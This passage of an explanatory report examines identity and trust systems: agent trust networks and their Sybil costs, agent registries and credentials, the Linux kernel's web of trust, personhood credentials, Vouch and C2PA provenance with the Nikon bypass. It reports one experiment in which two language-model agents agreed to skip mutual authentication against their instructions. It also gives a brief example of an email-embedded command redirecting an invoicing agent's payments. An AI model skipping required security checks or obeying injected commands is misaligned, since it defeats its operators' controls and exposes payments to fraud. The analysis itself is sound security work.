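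The formula treats the paths as independent evidence, so when two paths share a step, it counts the shared support twice and the score comes out too high. Larsen and Moghaddam calculate that the error is at most 1/16 when two paths of two steps each share one step, but they have not measured the error across a realistic network. Their bound also does not cover mistakes with a common cause, such as a fake forecasting record that fools both Ana's agent and Ben's.

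NostrAgent also uses the same weight to record how confident one agent is in another's ability and to determine how much the second agent's own attestations count. But an agent that forecasts the weather well may be a poor judge of other forecasters. PANDA merges these two judgements too, whereas PGP asks users to make them separately. The decay in NostrAgent at least makes distant opinions count for less.

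The decay also limits how much trust false identities can gain, but only slightly. In one test, with three links from honest agents into a group of false ones, trust in a false agent reached 0.714, compared with 1.0 for an honest agent. In another, trust in a ring of 20 false identities reached 0.998.

Larsen and Moghaddam therefore also rely on cost. NostrAgent ties an agent's key to small bitcoin payments for services, and they assume a minimum of 1,000 satoshis per identity (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). The ring of 20 would cost 20,000 satoshis, but an attacker may not need a score that high. Five false identities reached 0.48, nearly the score of a one-step path with full confidence, for 5,000 satoshis. That is $5 if a bitcoin is worth $100,000, a trivial expense for someone hoping to divert a $50,000 payment. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge this and describe the design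 as a deterrent to Sybil attacks that is "not formally Sybil-resistant".

NostrAgent does handle stolen keys better than PGP. When an operator creates an agent's identity, the operator also publishes a digest of the agent's next key. A thief who copies the current key cannot replace it with one of his own, because the new key would not match the digest. The operator can switch to the next key and keep the attestations the agent has earned. Signatures from the old key remain acceptable for a grace period, which is an hour by default. The operator has to reissue any authority the agent had delegated under the old key.

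Anyone can read the attestations and map which agents deal with one another, as researchers did with PGP's keyservers. Relays do not compare records, so a dishonest operator could publish conflicting statements to different relays without being caught. Searching for trust paths also slows sharply as the network grows. A query took 3 milliseconds with 100 agents and 2.4 seconds with 500.

### Central registries and outside issuers

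The Agent Name Service (ANS) starts from a central registration authority instead. The authority checks that an operator controls a web domain and issues a certificate that ties the agent's key to the domain and a version number. It records the registration in a public log that works much like Certificate Transparency. Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new certificate. The project joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026 with the support of 11 organisations. At least one directory of agents can already verify ANS identities.

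Two agents can recognise each other through ANS even if their operators have never met, a case where the web of trust usually fails. But the minimum registration proves only control of a domain, so the impostor in the $50,000 example could register the look-alike address and get a genuine certificate for it. To detect the fraud, the payment agent would need to know the supplier's real domain or check further evidence that ANS supports but does not require, such as a legal entity identifier (a standard code for a company).

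Similarly, the version number records which version the operator declared, not which one is running, and Courtney and colleagues leave checks on running software to future work. They also warn that the same company may run both the registration authority and the log. A break-in at that company could produce false registrations with no independent check, as happened at DigiNotar. They propose copying the log's digest to an outside ledger and having different organisations run the two services.

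Agents can also hold credentials from several issuers. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues give each agent an identifier whose public keys are listed on a shared ledger. Third parties issue the agent credentials, which are signed statements about it, such as its role or what it may do. Two agents exchange these credentials at the start of a conversation, without contacting the issuers. Each must trust the ledger and the other's issuers. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open who decides which issuers are trustworthy, but suggest adapting the European Union's lists of trusted issuers for people and companies.

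Their experiment also showed a risk in letting a language model run the security procedure. The agents, which used OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1, had written instructions for checking each other's credentials. In one of more than 800 runs, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed to continue with a one-way check, against their instructions. One case is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, particularly with newer models. More often the procedure failed, sometimes because a model had misspelt or dropped part of a credential. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary software pass the credentials between agents. A web of trust needs the same precaution, since its scoring rule works only if agents cannot skip it.

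Registration can also grow quickly without much vetting. ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on blockchains, has separate registries for identity, reputation and checks of an agent's work. An updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 identity registrations by 1 September 2026 but found that economic activity was still limited. The number of registrations is therefore a poor guide to how many agents do useful work.

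### A verified agent can still do harm

Critics object that verifying identity answers the wrong question. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer for agents will show who an agent is but not whether to trust it. Even if the supplier's invoicing agent is genuine, it may misread an order and bill for the wrong amount, or its operator may have given it bad instructions. An attacker could also hide a command in an email that the agent reads, telling it to replace the supplier's bank details with the attacker's. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout such an attack, because the agent still holds the right key.

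The ANS registration authority does not assess whether an agent behaves well. Its designers leave that to auditors and reputation services. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) likewise observes that website certificates authenticate domains, not conduct. Zimmermann made the same point about people when he said you could safely sign a sociopath's key.

The reply is that identity at least makes an operator answerable. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If an agent spends more than its user allowed, a record of who was involved, what authority they had and what they did would help decide who should pay. A supplier that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to supervise the agent.

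This works only if the key can be traced to someone who can be held responsible. A NostrAgent operator can create a key without registering anywhere, so a victim may be unable to identify the operator. Delegation makes this harder because, according to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action once authority has passed through three or four agents. NostrAgent's prototype attempts this with a chain of signed delegations that leads back to the operator's key, but somebody still has to connect that key to a person or company.

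Making operators easier to trace also puts the privacy of people who use agents at risk. Flanagan warns that services could link an agent's activities and learn that its user has a medical condition or is secretly looking for a new job. A service can sometimes avoid this by confirming that an agent is authorized without learning who authorized it.

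## Verifying human contributors and human-made content

An open-source project that accepts code from strangers may want to know whether a contributor is a real person, and whether that person wrote the code they submitted. AI models have made both questions harder to answer, because their output can pass for a person's emails and code.

### How the Linux kernel admits developers

In 2011 intruders broke into kernel.org, which distributes the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The site's administrators then had to verify developers' identities again. In *kernel.org status*, Anvin (2011) asked developers to make new keys and get as many colleagues as possible to sign them in person. A signer could check a key by phone only if they knew its owner well enough to testify in court that the owner was the person on the call.

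Kernel developers still use this web of trust. Regular contributors can add their key to the project's public collection if somebody already in it has signed the key. The aim, according to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, is to trace every key back to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development. By one 2026 count, the collection held 602 keys, each within five steps of his. An account on kernel.org requires signatures from at least two account holders. These accounts are mostly for maintainers, the developers who review and accept changes to part of the kernel.

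Under the rules in *Getting a kernel.org account*, a signature means that the signer has worked with the person and vouches for their identity. Signers don't need to see a passport. Developers who can't meet may use a video call, provided the signers have already met the applicant or worked with them for some time. On the call, the signers confirm the applicant's identity by appearance or by chatting about past work, and the applicant reads the key's fingerprint aloud. Signers should insist on a webcam and watch for deepfakes. But a signer who knows a colleague only from email has no face to compare, and much of their shared history is in public mailing-list archives, where an impostor could study it.

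The system is also more centralised than the one Zimmermann designed. Anvin told developers to upload their keys to keyservers, but the project no longer relies on keyservers for signatures, and its staff add keys to the collection by hand. A user who fully trusts Torvalds can validate only the keys he signed himself, and must approve more introducers or rely on the people who maintain the collection for the rest.

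### Three credentials in place of key signatures

In October 2024 Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, called for a new way to show that developers are real people with real working relationships. LF Decentralized Trust, a group within the foundation, describes the resulting proposal, known as First Person or Linux ID, in *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*. The group sees two main problems with the kernel's web of trust: its signatures publicly reveal who knows whom, and signing keys by hand is too slow for the tens of thousands of other open-source projects. The proposal has three main parts.

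Relationship credentials replace key signatures. When Alice and Bob meet, their apps create a pair of identifiers that they use only with each other, and each signs a credential for the other. They keep these credentials instead of uploading them, so outsiders cannot collect them and map a social network. Each identifier points to a current key, so Alice can change her key without asking Bob to sign again. Bob can also set an expiry date on the credential he signed, or revoke it.

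Because of this privacy, a stranger can no longer search public signatures for a chain leading to Alice, so Alice has to present evidence herself. A prototype described in Applied Social Media Lab's *ASML presents at the Linux Foundation Summit Week* (2026) lets an organisation add a statement that it witnessed the exchange, which helps only if the stranger trusts the organisation.

A community such as the kernel project can issue Alice a membership credential, which another project can accept without knowing any of her colleagues. This addresses the shortage of chains of trust between strangers and lets software do much of the verification. It also makes the kernel project a certificate authority for its members, because other projects now depend on its admission standards. Communities can join larger networks with common rules, but somebody then has to decide which communities belong. The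 First Person Cooperative was founded in October 2025 to run one such network.

The third part is the personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person. An issuer gives it to each person only once. This addresses a problem with PGP, which counts keys instead of people. The holder presents the credential through a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Alice could prove to a website that she is a person without revealing her name.

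The issuer of personhood credentials has the most power in this design, because it must recognise anyone who applies twice. LF Decentralized Trust rejects using a biometric database for this. In *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, Affinidi, a company building the software, suggests employers, governments or the Linux Foundation as issuers but does not explain how they would coordinate. If Alice qualifies with three issuers, she can present herself as three people unless they compare records, which would give up some of the privacy that the design promises.

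When the kernel developer Thorsten Leemhuis posted about the plan, someone replied to ask whether it was just PGP's 30-year-old web of trust. The relationship credentials are largely that, but with private signatures and easier key replacement. The other two credentials depart further from Zimmermann's design because institutions issue them.

### From a February trial to Prague

About 200 people tried the relationship credentials at a conference in February 2026. LF Decentralized Trust counted more than 650 connections between people and more than 250 between people and AI agents. Affinidi reported 251 "peer-to-peer connections" and 148 relationship credentials. The two groups may have counted different things, and Affinidi's 251 is close to LF Decentralized Trust's figure for connections with agents. The trial showed that people could use the app without training, but it did not test whether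 a determined impostor could fool them.

That week Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, helped present the project to Linux Foundation members. LF Decentralized Trust's session announcement, *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026), described the credentials as "being implemented" to replace the kernel's web of trust, but Affinidi wrote that the system was "still being explored". The Applied Social Media Lab reported that kernel maintainers at a workshop saw promise in the approach, but two of the lab's own engineers had drafted the specification for relationship credentials.

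LF Decentralized Trust aimed to have a version ready for the maintainers to review at their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026. The project's backers were due to speak at a Linux developers' conference in the same city the day before. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) promised a demonstration that the system was "ready to be adopted by kernel.org". They were scheduled to give a second talk, with audience participation, on 9 October.

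The maintainers do not appear to have published a verdict, and the kernel project has not announced that it will adopt the system. After the Prague meetings, its instructions for joining the collection of keys still required a PGP signature and mentioned no replacement.

### Would proof of personhood have stopped the XZ attack?

Zemlin's main example of the danger was the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. The project is separate from the kernel and had one overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin. From late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. Other accounts, which the attackers probably controlled, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor, which could have let the attackers run commands on a great many servers.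 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it the following month because remote logins took about half a second too long.

Jia Tan signed the release with his own PGP key, and the signature was valid. The key belonged to the person Collin had worked with under that name, so checking who held it would not have revealed a problem.

A personhood credential probably would not have stopped him either. Nobody outside the operation knows who Jia Tan was, but any member of the team could have applied for a credential as a real person. If a government was behind the attack, as many people suspect, it could have issued the credential itself. Relationship credentials would not necessarily have helped, because by 2024 Collin had worked with Jia Tan for more than two years and had good reason to vouch for him.

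Personhood credentials would have made parts of the attack harder. If Collin had ignored complaints from accounts without one, the attackers would have needed a different person or fraudulent credential for each account. A rule that maintainers must meet colleagues in person or by video would have forced somebody to appear as Jia Tan. Jia Tan would also have had trouble returning under a new name after a ban if the system let projects recognise banned people.

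Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, said of the system that "it just raises the cost." The company makes a stronger claim when it suggests that patience alone would no longer be enough, but an attacker with two or three years to spare can also collect credentials from several issuers. Reed and colleagues also mention North Korean developers who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These developers are real people, and a credential from an employer they have deceived would make their cover more convincing.

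Maintainers have long relied on a less formal check of whether a contributor behaves in familiar ways. After the 2011 break-in, a developer quoted in Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* said that he had checked a few signatures, but mostly trusted people because their commits and emails looked the way he expected. Jia Tan passed that check for two years. An AI model that can write competent patches and polite replies makes it easier for the next attacker to pass it under many names at once.

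### Vouch

Most maintainers have to deal with bad AI-generated contributions more often than with spies. Contributors can use AI to produce a plausible change in minutes without understanding it, and a maintainer may need an hour to find out that it is useless. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released Vouch in February 2026 to address this problem. He argued that the effort of writing a contribution used to keep most bad ones away, and that AI had removed this filter.

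A project using Vouch keeps a text file of approved usernames. It can also denounce people, which lists them as blocked. When someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code), software looks up the username and can automatically close the request if the person isn't approved. Each project decides who may vouch for others and what unapproved people can still do. It can also import other projects' lists, so that approval or denunciation in one project counts in another. Hashimoto described these shared lists as a web of trust.

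Hashimoto introduced Vouch in Ghostty, his terminal program. A newcomer first opens a discussion explaining what they want to change and why, in their own words and without AI. If a maintainer approves, the newcomer can submit code. Hashimoto called Vouch experimental, and its early use at Ghostty does not show how well shared lists would work among many projects.

Vouch has no cryptographic keys and relies on the code-hosting site to establish who controls an account. It does not check that the account belongs to a human, and an AI model could write the introduction. A vouch shows that a maintainer wants to hear from the account, which is closer to a judgement of behaviour than to PGP's validity. Importing a list resembles a PGP trust signature, since the project's maintainers accept decisions by people they may not know.

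The main objection is that newcomers face restrictions because of other people's bad submissions. Someone with no contacts who wants to fix one small bug now has to ask permission, wait and perhaps be ignored, and may decide not to bother. Projects find their future maintainers among such people. Ghostty's procedure makes this easier because a newcomer needs a good explanation rather than a contact in the project, but a maintainer still has to read every request.

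Critics worry more about denunciation. One quarrel or misunderstanding can put somebody on a public list of offenders that harms their standing in other projects, and Vouch itself provides no way to appeal. Projects that import one another's lists would spread mistaken denunciations as quickly as fair ones. Approval also offers little protection against a patient attacker. Jia Tan's early patches were useful, and a project using Vouch would very likely have approved him.

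### Signing something is not making it

Even if a project's maintainers know that Alice is a real person, they cannot tell from her signature whether she wrote the code. She can ask an AI model for a program, an essay or a picture and sign the result with her own key. The signature will be valid, but it shows only that somebody with her key endorsed the file.

The kernel's signatures have a similarly narrow purpose, which is to show that a downloaded release is identical to the copy on the developer's own computer, as Ryabitsev explains in *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*. They cannot show how the code got onto that computer. Git, the program that records the kernel's history, can also sign individual changes, but most kernel developers don't use this feature because they send changes to one another by email, and the conversion strips the signatures. A separate tool can sign the emails, which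 lets a maintainer verify who sent a change but not who or what wrote it.

Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether anyone can identify AI-generated patches if the people submitting them would rather not say. Cryptography can't identify them. The kernel project makes a human responsible for each patch through a "Signed-off-by" line, ordinary text in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit it. The project's rules forbid AI agents to add that line and ask developers to name any AI tool they used in a separate one. Debian has found it harder to settle on a rule, and in March 2026 it shelved a vote on AI-assisted contributions (*LWN.net Weekly Edition for March 12, 2026*, 2026).

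This may be enough for code, because a maintainer can test a patch regardless of who wrote it and mainly needs someone to take responsibility for it. A newspaper that receives a photograph of a bombed hospital cannot test it in the same way, so it needs evidence of where the photograph came from.

### How C2PA attaches a history to a file

The main standard for such evidence comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Suppose Alice photographs the hospital with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records statements about the picture, such as when and on what device it was taken. It then computes a digest of the image, combines the digest with the statements and signs the result with a private key stored in the camera. The signed package, called a manifest, is normally embedded in the image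 file.

Alice then crops the picture in an editing program. The program writes a second manifest, which lists the crop, contains the digest of the new image and refers to the camera's manifest, and signs it with its own key. A reader's software can check the whole history. If somebody later alters the image without adding a manifest, the digest no longer matches. An AI image generator can also sign its pictures and label them as generated.

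Anyone can remove a manifest, and many websites do so automatically when they process an upload. A picture without one may therefore be genuine. C2PA allows invisible watermarks that help software find a lost manifest, but only if someone has stored a copy.

A forger could label his own key "Nikon". To guard against this, C2PA keeps an official list of trusted certificate authorities, much as web browsers do. These authorities issue certificates to cameras and programs that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. If a signer's certificate does not trace back to an authority on the list, software will not report the signer as trusted.

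The signer is usually a device or a company's program, and Alice may not appear in the manifest. A related specification lets people and organisations add a signed statement of their own identity. This can show that Alice endorses the picture, but not that she made it.

### The Nikon case

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a software update. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it using the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture. The mode can take an existing file from the memory card as its first exposure. Horshack supplied a picture without credentials, and the camera signed the blended result as its own photograph. He showed that the trick also worked with an AI-generated image he had converted to Nikon's file format.

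A genuine Nikon camera signed Horshack's file with a genuine Nikon certificate, and the digest matched the image. Horshack did not need to steal a key or fool a certificate authority. The statement that the camera had captured the scene was false, and checking the signature could not reveal that.

Nikon suspended the service in early September and then revoked all the certificates issued for it. As a central authority, Nikon could at least act for everyone at once, as browser makers did with DigiNotar. But revocation could not separate forged pictures from genuine ones, because the same cameras had signed both, so photographers who had done nothing wrong lost the evidence attached to their work.

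Nikon can correct the multiple-exposure mode with another update. A harder problem is that anyone can photograph an AI-generated picture on a good screen, and a camera that works correctly will accurately record that it took a photograph. Sony has tried to counter this by having some of its cameras record depth information, which helps distinguish a real scene from a flat display.

### Provenance without a central list

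C2PA's specification allows software to let users keep a private store of signers they have decided to trust, which it compares to an address book. An editor who has worked with Alice for years could add her certificate after checking it with her. In PGP's terms, this is direct trust. The specification does not let signers in the store vouch for others, so the store has no introducers and cannot grow into a web of trust.

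Another alternative, SEAL, comes from Neal Krawetz, a forensic researcher and critic of C2PA. A signer publishes a public key in the domain name system (DNS) records for their domain, and readers' software uses the key to check that whoever controls the domain signed the file. SEAL doesn't need a list of approved authorities, but it relies on DNS rather than on people vouching for one another.

There are few proposals to use a real web of trust for photographs or text, and none seems to have had a substantial public test. A picture agency could, for example, sign the keys of its freelancers, and newspapers could choose which agencies to rely on as introducers. That would help photographers whose equipment or software is not on C2PA's list. But the shortage of chains between strangers would still be a problem, since most people who see a news photograph online have no connection to the person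 who took it.

It would not have exposed Horshack's forgery. Every introducer could have confirmed, correctly, that the key belonged to his camera.
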